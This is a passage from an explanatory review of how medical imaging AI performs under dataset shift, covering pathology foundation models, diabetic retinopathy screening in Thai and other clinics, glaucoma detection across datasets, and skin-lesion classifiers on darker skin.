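An older result, from *Quantifying the Scanner-Induced Domain Gap in Mitosis Detection* (Aubreville, 2021), looks much worse. The study tested models that find dividing cells in breast tumours. The average F1 score was 0.683 when the training and test images came from the same scanner, and 0.325 when the training images came from a single other scanner. F1 depends on the decision threshold as well as on how the model ranks candidate cells, so we can't tell from these figures alone how much of the loss recalibration could have recovered.

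Rankings of the pretrained models also depend on the test. *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation in computational pathology* (2026) tested classifiers for microsatellite instability, a genetic feature of some tumours, under different staining conditions. Classifiers built on two other pretrained models were more robust than those built on Virchow2, the best model in the 2025 comparison. One classifier built on a less robust pretrained model was among the top three for both accuracy and robustness. A hospital would therefore learn more from testing the finished classifier than from looking up the pretrained model's index.

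### Which corrections help

Some methods adjust the images or embeddings without changing the pretrained model. Kömen and colleagues found that stain normalisation and batch correction, which removes statistical differences between centres from the embeddings, reduced errors but did not eliminate them. When Carretero and colleagues tested ComBat, a common form of batch correction, it lowered their combined score in 34 of 48 comparisons, and by an average of 0.63 percentage points across all 48. They suggest that ComBat may also remove useful information about the disease, the same problem Bouaziz and Chebouba had with chest X-rays.

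Further training of the pretrained model looks more promising. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) reports that the average PathoROB index of ten models rose from 0.72 to 0.87 after fine-tuning. Every model became more robust, with no observed loss of performance on other tasks.

*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) describes training a model to give similar embeddings to patches from matching places in the tissue, recorded with different stains and scanners. This needs no diagnoses, but somebody has to prepare and scan the matching slides. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues, 2025) describes a related method that is applied while training the final classifier, so the underlying embeddings remain as sensitive to the scanner as before.

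*One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models* (Hou and Huang, 2026) describes a way to adjust for scanner differences without rescanning each new slide. The method learns from slides scanned on several machines, then uses other regions of a new slide to estimate how its scanner has shifted the embeddings. It brought embeddings from different scanners 16.3% to 38.5% closer together, but this does not guarantee a more accurate diagnosis.

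A few local slides may help as much as a more elaborate method. Thiringer and colleagues describe a study of six pretrained models on sarcomas, which are cancers of bone and soft tissue. Adding a few slides with different staining to the classifier's training set recovered part of the lost performance. The single extra slide in the Camelyon17 experiment had a similar effect.

### Benchmarks and clinical use

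All the failures described here occurred in research tests on archived slides, and researchers designed some of those tests to encourage shortcuts. The tests show that a pathology model's output can depend on which laboratory a slide came from, but not how often products in use make wrong diagnoses for that reason. Jonas Dippel, a PathoROB co-author, wrote for BIFOLD (2025) that pathology AI had not yet moved into routine diagnosis. By June 2026, BIFOLD was describing foundation models as starting to support clinical work.

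*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a test closer to ordinary practice. It presents PulmoFoundation, a model pretrained on 88 million patches of lung tissue. The developers tested the model on 21 external groups of patients from eight institutions, and then on 1,357 consecutive patients in routine practice, where its performance remained stable without retraining.

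## Diabetic eye screening in Thai clinics: images the model would not grade

The eye-screening program that Google tested in Thai clinics gave no grade to photographs that fell below a set standard of quality. A typical pathology model, by contrast, scores every slide it receives, however unusual the stain. Withholding grades kept the program from giving unreliable results for images unlike its training data, but nurses and patients had to deal with the ungraded photographs.

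Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This condition, called diabetic retinopathy, can cause blindness. Early treatment often prevents that, so health services regularly photograph the retinas of people with diabetes. Graders rate the disease in each photograph as none, mild, moderate, severe or proliferative. At the proliferative stage, fragile new vessels grow. Many programmes refer patients to an eye doctor if their retinopathy is moderate or worse. Graders also look for macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina.

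Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists, half of them in Bangkok, according to *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues, 2019). A national screening programme began in 2013 and aimed to screen 60% of diabetic patients in each region, but it reached fewer than half each year. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) reports that nurses photographed patients' eyes and emailed the normal-looking images to an ophthalmologist in batches covering several weeks. Answers usually came one to two weeks later. MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020) reports that the whole process could take up to ten weeks, whereas Google's program was meant to give a result in under ten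 minutes.

### Accuracy on archived photographs

Google published its first model in 2016. The team trained it on more than 128,000 retinal images, and it reached sensitivity above 96% and specificity above 93% on two separate test sets (*A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia*, 2026). In 2018 the tool, by then named ARDA, received the European CE mark, which also covered Thailand.

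Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues then tested the program on 25,326 archived images from all 13 Thai health regions. They compared it with the regional graders who had originally read the images, who were ophthalmologists, nurses or technicians. An international panel of retinal specialists settled most of the disagreements. In the main analysis, the team assumed that the program and the grader were both right whenever they agreed, which inflates the measured accuracy of both. The team therefore had the panel check a 5% sample of those cases and estimated what a full check would have shown.

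| Moderate retinopathy or worse | Program | Regional graders |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, main analysis | 96.8% | 73.4% |
| Specificity, main analysis | 95.6% | 98.0% |
| Sensitivity, estimated for a full check | 86.2% | 61.1% |
| Specificity, estimated for a full check | 93.4% | 95.9% |

The program's sensitivity was much higher either way. It also worked with a mix of cameras. *Influence of Different Types of Retinal Cameras* lists seven camera models in the Thai programme, with resolutions from 2 to 18 megapixels.

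But these figures cover only photographs that both the grader and the program classed as gradable. One or both classed 4,595 of the 29,943 images (15%) as ungradable, and Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues acknowledge that leaving them out may have inflated the results. A researcher can easily drop such images from an archive, but a clinic still has to give those patients an answer.

### What happened in eleven clinics

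Over eight months, Emma Beede, a user-experience researcher at Google, and her colleagues visited 11 clinics in Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai provinces, where they interviewed nurses and watched them use the program. MIT Technology Review reports that the program rejected more than a fifth of the images. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor lighting, and Okolo (2020) adds in *AI in the "Real World"* that clinics lacked rooms suited to high-quality photographs.

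The camera photographs the retina through the pupil, which narrows in a bright room, so less of the flash reaches the retina and the picture may come out dark or blurred. Eye drops widen the pupil, but they take time to work, and staff have to watch for patients whose eyes stop draining fluid properly because of the drops. *A Model for Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Communities in Thailand* states that up to 30% of photographs taken without drops may be unreadable. The conditions in the clinics had therefore caused an acquisition shift.

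Slow internet connections also delayed screening in several clinics, because the program ran on remote servers and nurses had to upload every image. One nurse said patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. while the clinic screened only ten people in two hours.

At first, the study's protocol automatically referred every patient with an ungradable image to an ophthalmologist, which meant a trip to another clinic on another day. This was hard for patients who had no car or could not easily take time off work. Nurses lost time retaking or editing photographs and were frustrated when the model rejected ones that looked healthy to them.

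Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, reports that the team changed the rule during the study so that eye specialists reviewed ungradable images alongside medical records and referred only the patients who seemed to need it. This cut unnecessary travel without any change to the model. When the program worked, nurses could identify a positive case immediately and refer the patient sooner, and one nurse had screened 1,000 patients on her own.

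Okolo argues that the team should have studied the clinics' routines more closely before deployment. But Beede and colleagues did their fieldwork before any wide rollout, with consenting patients and under medical supervision. Still, the team had reason to expect many rejections, given the 15% in the archive study, and could have had a rule for handling them ready on the first day.

### Why a refusal differs from a wrong diagnosis

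Refusing to grade is a sensible response to dataset shift. A program that confidently reports "no retinopathy" for a dark, blurred photograph may send home someone who is going blind, and nobody will notice the error. People can see a refusal and act on it. But developers usually calculate sensitivity and specificity only on the graded images, so a program can improve both by refusing more of the difficult ones.

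A rough calculation shows that refusals can more than double a clinic's referrals without changing the program's accuracy on the images it grades. Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 patients, of whom 120 have retinopathy that needs referral, about the share in the Thai archive. With 97% sensitivity and 96% specificity, a program that graded everyone would correctly refer 116 of the 120 and wrongly refer 35 of the other 880, for a total of 151. Now suppose the program refuses to grade 200 patients' images and the clinic refers all 200. If those patients are as healthy as the rest, total referrals rise to about 321. These include 176 refused patients without referable retinopathy, compared with 28 false alarms from graded images.

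Patients whose images the model refuses are probably less healthy than the rest. *Diabetic Retinopathy Assessment Variability Among Eye Care Providers* cites a finding that half of patients with ungradable images have significant eye disease. Cataract, for example, clouds the lens, which spoils the photograph. So a clinic can't simply ignore refusals or switch the filter off.

The nurses' frustration does not prove that the filter was too strict. Human readers disagree widely about which photographs are usable, and in the same study their rejection rates ranged from 3% to 27%. Specialists reviewed a sample of archived Thai images whose quality the program and the regional grader had judged differently, and they agreed with the program 71% of the time. Taking better photographs and having a person quickly check the rejected ones would probably have been better remedies than loosening the filter.

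### The prospective Thai study

The fieldwork ran alongside a prospective accuracy study, probably the one Ruamviboonsuk, Tiwari and colleagues (2022) report in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*. Between December 2018 and March 2020, nine primary care sites in the national programme used the model on patients as they came in. Regional retina specialists read every image again as a safety measure. The analysis covered 7,651 patients.

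| Vision-threatening retinopathy | Program | Specialists who re-read the images |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94.7% | 93.5% |
| Sensitivity | 91.4% | 84.8% |
| Specificity | 95.4% | 95.5% |
| Positive predictive value | 79.2% | 75.6% |

This is good evidence that the program could recognise serious disease in ordinary Thai clinics about as well as a specialist. The higher sensitivity was statistically significant, while the difference in accuracy was not.

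The study is less informative about images the model would not grade. It excluded people who could not have even one eye photographed, a group likely to include some of the hardest cases. The sites referred 2,412 patients (31.5%), but that total combines retinopathy, macular oedema, ungradable images and poor eyesight, so it does not show how many people travelled because of an ungradable image. Because specialists checked everything, the study did not test what would happen if the model worked alone.

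Yuan and Lee (2022) raise further doubts in their commentary, *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*. The study did not prove that immediate results made patients more likely to attend a referral, or that the software saved staff time. The national programme's usual graders are not retina specialists, so using the software with them might be less accurate. Slow connections and camera problems still had no validated solutions. Clinics that find more disease also need places to refer the additional patients.

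*The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases* (2026) describes a trial in Rwanda in which 51.5% of patients attended their referral when they got an AI-supported result immediately, compared with 39.6% when they waited for human grading. This is a useful gain, but nearly half of the referred patients who got immediate results still did not attend.

### Seven commercial programs on American veterans

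One program's good performance in one country's clinics is weak evidence that other companies' programs will do well. Lee, Yanagihara and colleagues (2021), in *Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study*, invited 23 companies to a comparison. Five companies took part with seven programs, on condition that the results did not identify them. All seven programs were in clinical use somewhere or had regulatory approval.

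The programs processed 311,604 images from 23,724 veterans in Seattle and Atlanta, including those of poor quality. Each program had to decide whether to refer the patient, either for any retinopathy or because an image was unusable. Sensitivity ranged from 51.0% to 85.9% and specificity from 60.4% to 83.7%, measured against the original grades from the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA).

The study counted ungradable images as positives, so the lowest figure does not mean that a program missed half of all retinopathy. Of the 8,465 visits that should have led to a referral, 3,861 (46%) had an ungradable image and no diagnosis. If a VA reader had rejected a photograph and a program graded it as normal, the study counted a miss. Some of the range may therefore reflect disagreement about image quality.

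The same choice affects the comparison between the two cities.

| | Seattle | Atlanta |
|---|---|---|
| Eye drops for every patient | No | Yes |
| Visits with an ungradable image | 16.2% | 2.5% |
| Visits with retinopathy | 13.7% | 12.3% |
| Programs' positive predictive value | 42.0% to 62.9% | 24.8% to 39.1% |

Lee and colleagues suggest that positive predictive value was lower in Atlanta because retinopathy was rarer there, at 14.8% against 30.0%. Those percentages include the ungradable visits. Without them, the two cities had nearly the same rate of disease, so most of the apparent prevalence shift came from differences in photography. Both cities used the same model of camera, but Atlanta also trained its technicians extensively and had them retake poor images, so the eye drops may not be the only reason its images were better.

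Independent experts regraded 735 visits, which provided the clearest evidence of missed disease. On the gradable images, the VA readers had caught every case of moderate or worse retinopathy. Three programs did about as well, but three others did significantly worse, and one of those missed 26% of proliferative cases, which need treatment most urgently. Regulatory approval or clinical use elsewhere had not ensured that a program was safe for these veterans.

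### Results from India

Tests in India show a similar spread between programs. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (2025) reports sensitivities from 59.7% to 97.7% and specificities from 14.3% to 96.0% across several programs. At a specificity of 14.3%, a program would refer six of every seven people who did not need referral. The program with the best specificity and overall accuracy had a sensitivity of only 68.3%.

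Google's ARDA did much better. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports on a random sample of 4,537 of the more than 600,000 patients ARDA had screened. Sensitivity for severe or proliferative retinopathy was 97.0% and specificity 96.4%. The program had graded the cases it missed as moderate, so none of these patients got an all-clear. The team included employees of Google and of Aravind Eye Hospital, the program's long-standing Indian partner, but a random sample from routine use is a stronger test than a curated archive. These figures don't measure how many patients needed a second photograph or an extra trip.

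*A Cascaded Edge-Cloud Architecture for Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* (2026) proposes addressing the connection problem with a small model on the clinic's own device, which clears apparently healthy images and uploads only the rest to a larger model. This saves time and data, but if the small model wrongly clears a patient, the image never reaches the larger model. The design has so far been tested on a public dataset that does not represent clinics with poor connections.

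### Glaucoma: when a new threshold is not enough

Without a quality filter, a network scores every photograph, including those from unfamiliar sources, on which it can be less accurate. In *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Glaucoma Detection CNNs*, Rahman, Ahmed and Ahmed (2026) trained five standard networks to detect glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. They trained each network on each of three public image collections, two from Spain and one called ORIGA, and tested it on the other two. The average AUC was 0.913 on new images from the training collection and 0.702 on images from the other collections.

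They then chose a new decision threshold for each network, using labels for 10% of the images in the new collection, and tested the thresholds on the rest.

| On collections the network had not seen | Original threshold | New threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 72.6% | 60.9% |
| Specificity | 50.6% | 67.0% |
| Average of the two | 61.6% | 63.9% |

Recalibration worked well for breast screening in Grampian because the program still ranked the women correctly. Here the ranking had deteriorated, so the new threshold mostly reduced false alarms by missing more cases. In the most extreme pairing, the networks flagged over 90% of the glaucoma cases before recalibration, but also about 80% of the healthy eyes. The new threshold brought sensitivity and specificity to about 60% each.

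Training on two collections together did not reliably improve performance on the third. The average AUC was 0.695, compared with 0.702 for networks trained on a single collection. The pooled networks did better than those trained on the worse of the two collections but not as well as those trained on the better one, so pooling gave some protection against a bad choice of training data. Matching each image's colours to the training collection, or varying colours more strongly during training, helped more and raised the AUC to about 0.755.

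The collections held only 485 to 705 images each, so a larger and more varied training set might do better. The team also repeated each experiment with only three random seeds. On a fourth collection, G1020, every network scored close to 0.5, including those trained on G1020 itself. Even the relative size of the hollow in the optic nerve head, a standard sign of glaucoma, barely separated its "glaucoma" images from its "normal" ones. The labels may be wrong, and a poor result on a collection with unreliable labels would not show that a model had failed to transfer.

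## Skin-lesion diagnosis on darker skin and in underrepresented populations

Programs that diagnose skin lesions from photographs have to handle varied cameras and lighting, as eye-screening programs do, but the main concern is that developers trained most of them on pictures of light skin. Several did worse on dark skin when researchers tested them. Skin cancer is rarer in people with dark skin, but doctors tend to diagnose it later, when it is more often fatal. It is hard to tell how much of the programs' worse performance comes from skin colour itself, because people with dark skin also tend to get different kinds of skin cancer.

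### How researchers measure skin tone

Most studies use the Fitzpatrick scale, which the dermatologist Thomas Fitzpatrick introduced in the 1970s to help doctors choose safe doses of ultraviolet treatment. It sorts people by how their skin reacts to sunlight, from type I, which always burns and never tans, to type VI, which is deeply pigmented and almost never burns. Researchers usually count types I and II as light skin and types V and VI as dark.

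Bhagwat, Wittles and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of Fitzpatrick Skin Type Prompting on Diagnostic Accuracy*, point out that the Fitzpatrick scale agrees poorly with objective measurements of skin colour. Doctors and researchers also assign its skin types inconsistently, and sometimes use them as a stand-in for race.

Fitzpatrick 17k, a widely used collection of 16,523 images from two online atlases, has skin-type labels from trained non-experts. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* merged the six skin types into three pairs to account for expected labeling errors. Random labeling errors tend to make a gap between patients with light and dark skin look smaller than it is, because each group includes some patients who belong in the other.

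### Who is in the image collections

In 2018 Adewole Adamson and Avery Smith warned in *JAMA Dermatology* that software for diagnosing skin cancer might work less well for people with dark skin. They noted that the images in the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) archive, a leading public source of training data, came largely from fair-skinned people in the United States, Europe and Australia. They based their prediction on the make-up of the data because hardly anyone had suitable images to test it directly.

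Most collections do not record skin tone. *Artificial Intelligence in the Non-Invasive Detection of Melanoma* cites an assessment in which only 2.1% of images had a skin-type label. *Exploring the Diagnostic Capability of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* (Dowie, 2025) cites a review of 232 studies of skin-cancer programs. Only 1.3% of the studies described patients' Fitzpatrick types, and only 3.2% of the images showed types IV to VI.

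Which patients are underrepresented depends on where the training data came from. The melanoma review also mentions an algorithm trained mainly on East Asian skin that did poorly on white Americans. Similarly, a kidney model trained mostly on men may do poorly on women.

### A test on 656 biopsied lesions

Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues carried out the best-known test in *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set* (2022). They assembled Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI), a set of 656 photographs taken in Stanford's clinics between 2010 and 2020. Staff photographed each lesion before a biopsy, usually with a smartphone from about six inches away. The diagnoses came from examining the tissue under a microscope, not from the photographs. No earlier public benchmark had included biopsy-confirmed cancers on dark skin.

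The team searched the records for Black, Hispanic and Latino patients who had had a biopsy. Two dermatologists confirmed each patient's skin type using the clinic notes, the image of the lesion and, if available, a photograph of the patient. For every lesion on dark skin, the team looked for one on light skin with the same biopsy diagnosis, in a patient of the same sex and within ten years of the same age. The two diagnoses also had to fall within the same three-year period, because phone cameras had improved over the decade. If there was no match, the team accepted a lesion of a similar category, such as a different non-melanoma skin cancer. This produced 208 images of light skin, including 49 cancers, and 207 of dark skin, including 48 cancers. The other 241 images, of skin types III and IV, were not matched.

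The team tested three algorithms that classify a lesion as benign or malignant. ModelDerm was already available online. DeepDerm was the team's reconstruction of a 2017 Stanford classifier. HAM 10000 used the same type of network as DeepDerm, but the team trained it on a public collection of 10,015 dermoscopic images, which doctors take through a handheld magnifier with its own light. Three dermatologists also judged the photographs, and the team combined their votes into a score.

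| AUC | ModelDerm | DeepDerm | HAM 10000 | Dermatologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | 0.93 to 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.92 | |
| All 656 DDI images | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Light skin (types I and II) | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Dark skin (types V and VI) | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.62 |

These figures come from the team's March 2022 manuscript, and *Science Advances* published the study that August. All three algorithms did worse on dark skin than on light skin, and DeepDerm did no better than guessing on dark skin. But the overall drop from the original results was much larger than the gap between skin tones. Even on light skin, every algorithm's AUC was at least 0.20 lower than its original AUC.

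Much of that overall fall is probably unrelated to skin tone. Doctors seldom biopsy obviously harmless lesions, so the benign lesions in DDI are the ones that look like cancer, and the dermatologists found them hard too. HAM 10000 also underwent an acquisition shift, from dermoscopic images in training to ordinary photographs in DDI. A change of hospital is less likely to explain DeepDerm's fall, because its training data included images from the same Stanford sites, as *Disparities in Dermatology AI* (2021), a workshop version of the study, notes.

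The workshop version used 440 images, with very few of skin types III and IV, and its overall AUCs were lower, at 0.60, 0.53 and 0.65. The AUCs rose in the later version because the team had added 216 images of medium skin, not because the algorithms had improved. An overall AUC on a diverse dataset therefore depends on how many patients of each skin tone the dataset contains.

### Sensitivity at a fixed threshold

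Daneshjou and colleagues kept the thresholds that had worked best on each algorithm's original test data, as a company selling the program might.

| | Sensitivity, light skin | Sensitivity, dark skin | Specificity, light skin | Specificity, dark skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 41% | 12% | 75% | 89% |
| DeepDerm | 69% | 23% | 38% | 68% |
| HAM 10000 | 2% | 6% | 99% | 99% |

DeepDerm caught 34 of the 49 cancers on light skin and 11 of the 48 on dark skin. This gap looks far worse than the difference in AUC, partly because DeepDerm generally gave images of dark skin lower scores. By calculation, it flagged about 64% of light-skin images and 30% of dark-skin ones. A lower threshold for dark skin would have caught more cancers, but with an AUC of 0.50, it would also have flagged benign lesions at about the same rate.

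HAM 10000 had the highest AUC of the three algorithms, but it classified almost everything as benign and missed 94% of the cancers. It also had the widest AUC gap between skin tones. Comparing sensitivity alone would hide this gap, because sensitivity was slightly higher on dark skin, where the algorithm found three cancers, than on light skin, where it found one.

The differences in sensitivity for ModelDerm and DeepDerm were statistically significant. The AUC gaps are less certain because the 95% intervals for light and dark skin overlap for every algorithm. A rough calculation from those intervals suggests that only the HAM 10000 gap is larger than chance would easily produce. But all three gaps are in the same direction, so chance is a poor explanation for the whole pattern.

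### Skin colour or kind of cancer?

The matching kept the share of cancers equal but not the types of cancer. Common types, such as melanoma and squamous cell carcinoma, made up 42 of the 49 cancers on light skin but only 16 of the 48 on dark skin. Housley, Samia and Motaparthi (2025) note in *Performance Evaluation of ChatGPT-4o in Dermatological Diagnoses Across Fitzpatrick Skin Types* that DDI has no images of basal cell carcinoma, the most common skin cancer, on skin of types V and VI. The algorithms had learned mostly from common cancers, so they would have done worse on the dark-skin group even if skin colour did not affect their accuracy.

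Daneshjou and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis without the uncommon diseases, benign and malignant.

| Common diseases only | ModelDerm | DeepDerm | HAM 10000 | Dermatologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, light skin | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| AUC, dark skin | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| Sensitivity, light skin | 45% | 71% | 2% | 93% |
| Sensitivity, dark skin | 25% | 31% | 6% | 62% |

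The AUC gap disappeared for ModelDerm and for the dermatologists, which suggests that for them it came largely from the mix of diseases. It remained for DeepDerm and HAM 10000, but 16 cancers are too few to draw a firm conclusion. The interval for DeepDerm on dark skin runs from 0.42 to 0.67, so its true AUC there could be higher than the 0.64 it scored on light skin.

ModelDerm may have benefited from training on images of both white and Asian patients, while the other two algorithms were trained mostly on images of white patients. ModelDerm detected about 48% of the cancers on medium skin (calculated by subtraction from the published figures), a higher share than on light skin. But the medium-skin images were not matched to the others, so the lesions on medium skin may have been easier to diagnose.

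A separate study from Google, *Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*, attributes more of the problem to disease mix. It found an association between a skin model's errors and several categories of disease, but none with demographic factors. The model's accuracy on one new collection of images rose from 71% to 79% when the researchers resampled the collection to match the mix of conditions in the development data.

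A program may miss a cancer because of its colour or because of its type. The harm to the patient is much the same, but the remedy depends on the cause. Acral lentiginous melanoma, which grows on the palms, soles and nails, makes up a larger share of melanomas in people with dark skin, so a program that handles it badly will fail those patients more often. If disease mix is the main cause, adding pictures of common cancers on dark skin won't be enough, and developers will also have to collect pictures of uncommon ones.

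### Labels, photographs and the number of images

Many developers train on labels that dermatologists assigned from images. In DDI, the dermatologists' majority vote identified 84% of cancers on light skin and 40% on dark skin, according to the manuscript's table. (The text gives 72% and 59%, but only the table's figures fit the reported p-value.) A program trained on labels with errors of this kind learns to classify many cancers on dark skin as benign. But wrong labels cannot be the only cause of the gap, because the algorithm trained on HAM 10000 had the widest AUC gap even though biopsies had confirmed every cancer in its training data.

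Poor photographs are a less likely cause in this study, because the three dermatologists' ratings of each image's quality did not differ significantly between light and dark skin. Cameras may still record some signs, such as redness, less well on dark skin, even when the picture is sharp.

Equal numbers of training images may not remove the gap either. In *Performance of Artificial Intelligence Imaging Models in Detecting Dermatological Manifestations*, Aggarwal (2021) trained one model on images of lighter skin and another on the same number of images of darker skin. Dowie reports their accuracy for melanoma as 60% on lighter skin and 53% on darker skin. With 150 images in each set, this difference could easily be due to chance.

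Dowie also describes a much larger gap in Uganda, where a program called Skin Image Search diagnosed 17% of conditions correctly on type VI skin. Its developers had reported 69.9% on light skin. The two tests differed in country, cameras and diseases as well as skin tone. In Uganda, the program was right about 80% of dermatitis cases and none of the fungal infections, so disease mix clearly mattered there as well.

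### Why fine-tuning worked and robust training did not

Daneshjou and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to retrain DeepDerm on its original data with methods meant to make a model work equally well for different groups. Two of these methods, group DRO and CORAL, had also failed to help on the Camelyon17 tissue slides. The third, CDANN, penalises features that reveal an image's source, as did one of the methods tried on chest X-rays. The other remedy was fine-tuning on 60% of DDI. The team used another 20% to choose the final version and the remaining 20% to test it, averaging the results over 20 random splits.

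| AUC | Light skin | Dark skin |
|---|---|---|
| DeepDerm, original | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| DeepDerm, group DRO | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| DeepDerm, CORAL | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| DeepDerm, CDANN | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| DeepDerm, fine-tuned on DDI | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| HAM 10000, original | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| HAM 10000, fine-tuned on DDI | 0.74 | 0.77 |

The robust methods only change how a network uses its existing training images. If those images include almost no cancers on dark skin, reweighting them won't teach the network what such cancers look like. Fine-tuning on DDI added about 29 examples of these cancers.

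This was also a hard test for the robust methods. DeepDerm's training images had no skin-type labels, so the team grouped them by source and by whether they showed a cancer. This meant the methods were evening out differences between five image sources rather than between skin tones. They might have done better with skin-type labels and a reasonable number of dark-skin images.

The fine-tuning result does not prove that diverse skin tones caused the improvement, because the new images also came from the same clinics and kinds of phone as the test images, with the same mix of biopsied lesions. DeepDerm's AUC on light skin also rose, by 0.11, which is more easily explained by training on Stanford's photographs than by training on dark skin. A version fine-tuned only on DDI's light-skin images would have helped separate these effects, but the manuscript does not describe one.

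Each test set contained only about ten cancers on dark skin. DDI's 656 images came from 570 patients, and the manuscript does not mention keeping each patient's images together when splitting the data, so some patients may have been in both the training and test sets. The fine-tuned models beat the dermatologists on dark skin, but only on test images from DDI itself.

### Surgical ink and rulers

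Doctors often draw on the skin around a suspicious lesion before removing it, and they may lay a ruler beside it to record its size. Ink and rulers can therefore be more common in pictures of cancer, and a classifier could learn to treat them as signs of malignancy. Members of the group that built the 2017 Stanford classifier later noticed that it seemed more likely to call a lesion malignant when the picture included a ruler.

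In 2019 Julia Winkler and colleagues in Heidelberg tested how ink markings on the skin affected a commercial neural network, using images of 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas with and without markings. Ink reduced specificity from 84% to 46% and raised sensitivity from 96% to 100%. The AUC fell only from 0.97 to 0.92, so the ink mostly raised scores for moles and melanomas alike. Cropping out the ink raised specificity to 97%. This worked because ink is mostly beside the lesion, whereas cropping had failed on chest X-rays because traces of the hospital appeared throughout the image.

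Markings in the images do not explain the results on DDI. For ModelDerm and HAM 10000, accuracy was not correlated with whether an image had markings. DeepDerm was correct somewhat less often on images with markings (a correlation of −0.20), but fewer of the dark-skin images had them, so markings cannot account for its poor results on dark skin.

Unfamiliar diseases seem to reduce diagnostic accuracy more than image artefacts such as stray objects do. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* describes an analysis of a 2019 ISIC competition in which the best algorithm's accuracy, averaged over the diagnoses, fell from 82.0% on a familiar benchmark to 58.8% on a more realistic dataset. Diagnoses absent from the training data were particularly difficult, while the effect of artefacts varied with the diagnosis.

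### Doctors with AI help

In practice, a doctor usually sees the program's suggestion and decides what to do with it. In an older experiment described in *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence to Improve the Diversity of Dermatological Skin Color Pathology*, using a neural network raised 12 dermatologists' accuracy on melanoma from 65.0% to 73.6%. *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones* (Groh, Badri and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger online experiment that tested whether patients of every skin tone benefit equally.

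The study included 389 dermatologists and 459 primary-care doctors from 39 countries. Each doctor saw single images from a set of 364 and could name up to three possible diseases for each. The set had roughly equal numbers of images for each Fitzpatrick skin type. Most images showed one of eight diseases that look like inflammation, including eczema, Lyme disease and cutaneous T-cell lymphoma, a rare cancer that can resemble a rash. After answering, the doctors saw a program's suggestion and could add it to their list, put it first or ignore it.

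Without help, the dermatologists' lists contained the right disease for 38% of images and the primary-care doctors' lists for 19%. Across all participants, accuracy was four percentage points lower on dark skin. Both groups would also have sent patients with the lymphoma for a biopsy less often if the patients had dark skin. The accuracy gap was seven points among primary-care doctors who saw mostly white patients, which suggests that experience with dark skin matters.

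Groh and colleagues deliberately chose a program that was about equally accurate on all skin tones. With its help, the share of correct first choices on the eight main diseases rose from 27% to 36% for dermatologists and from 13% to 22% for primary-care doctors. The accuracy gap between light and dark skin did not change significantly for dermatologists, but it widened by five percentage points for primary-care doctors. Their average gain of nine points means they still improved on dark skin, though less than on light skin. Groh and colleagues suggest that the program prompted them to consider diseases they did not know how to rule out on dark skin.

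Testing a program's own accuracy by skin tone is therefore not enough to show that it will help patients equally. Even a small design change, reversing the order of the three response buttons, changed the dermatologists' share of correct first choices by 12 percentage points. But the experiment used single photographs with no history or examination, and few of the diseases were tumours, so the size of the effect in a clinic could be quite different.

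The gap in doctors' diagnostic accuracy between light and dark skin varies by disease. Ding, Chin and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy in dermatology across skin tones*, found 16 studies of doctors and medical students. Accuracy was lower on darker skin in 11 of them, higher in three and no different in two. Some fungal infections were easier to recognise on dark skin, perhaps because they change its pigment more visibly. None of the studies took place in a country where most people have dark skin, so they cannot show whether the diseases are inherently harder to see on dark skin or the doctors had less practice with it.

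### Results from 2025 and 2026

Tjiu and Lu (2025), in *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, combined 18 studies with more than 70,000 test images. The pooled AUC was 0.88. In the six studies that gave results by skin tone, the AUC was 0.89 for lighter skin (types I to III) and 0.82 for darker skin (types IV to VI). The AUC was also lower in smartphone use (0.81) than in specialist clinics (0.90).

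The 0.07 gap is smaller than the gaps in DDI, but it suggests that the problem extends beyond one dataset. It does not show that skin colour caused the gap, because the pooled comparison did not match patients by disease. Tjiu and Lu also required the studies to compare programs with human experts, usually dermatologists. If the experts were wrong more often about dark skin, some of the programs' apparent errors on dark skin may have been correct.

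Patients can now also show a lesion to a general-purpose chatbot. Housley and colleagues tested GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, on 324 DDI images. It recognised 100% of melanomas on light skin, 29% on medium skin and 43% on dark skin. The 95% intervals are very wide (57% to 100% for light skin) and are consistent with totals of only five melanomas on light skin, seven on medium skin and seven on dark skin. The model's ability to separate benign from malignant lesions did not differ significantly by skin tone. This evidence is weak, and newer models have since replaced GPT-4o.

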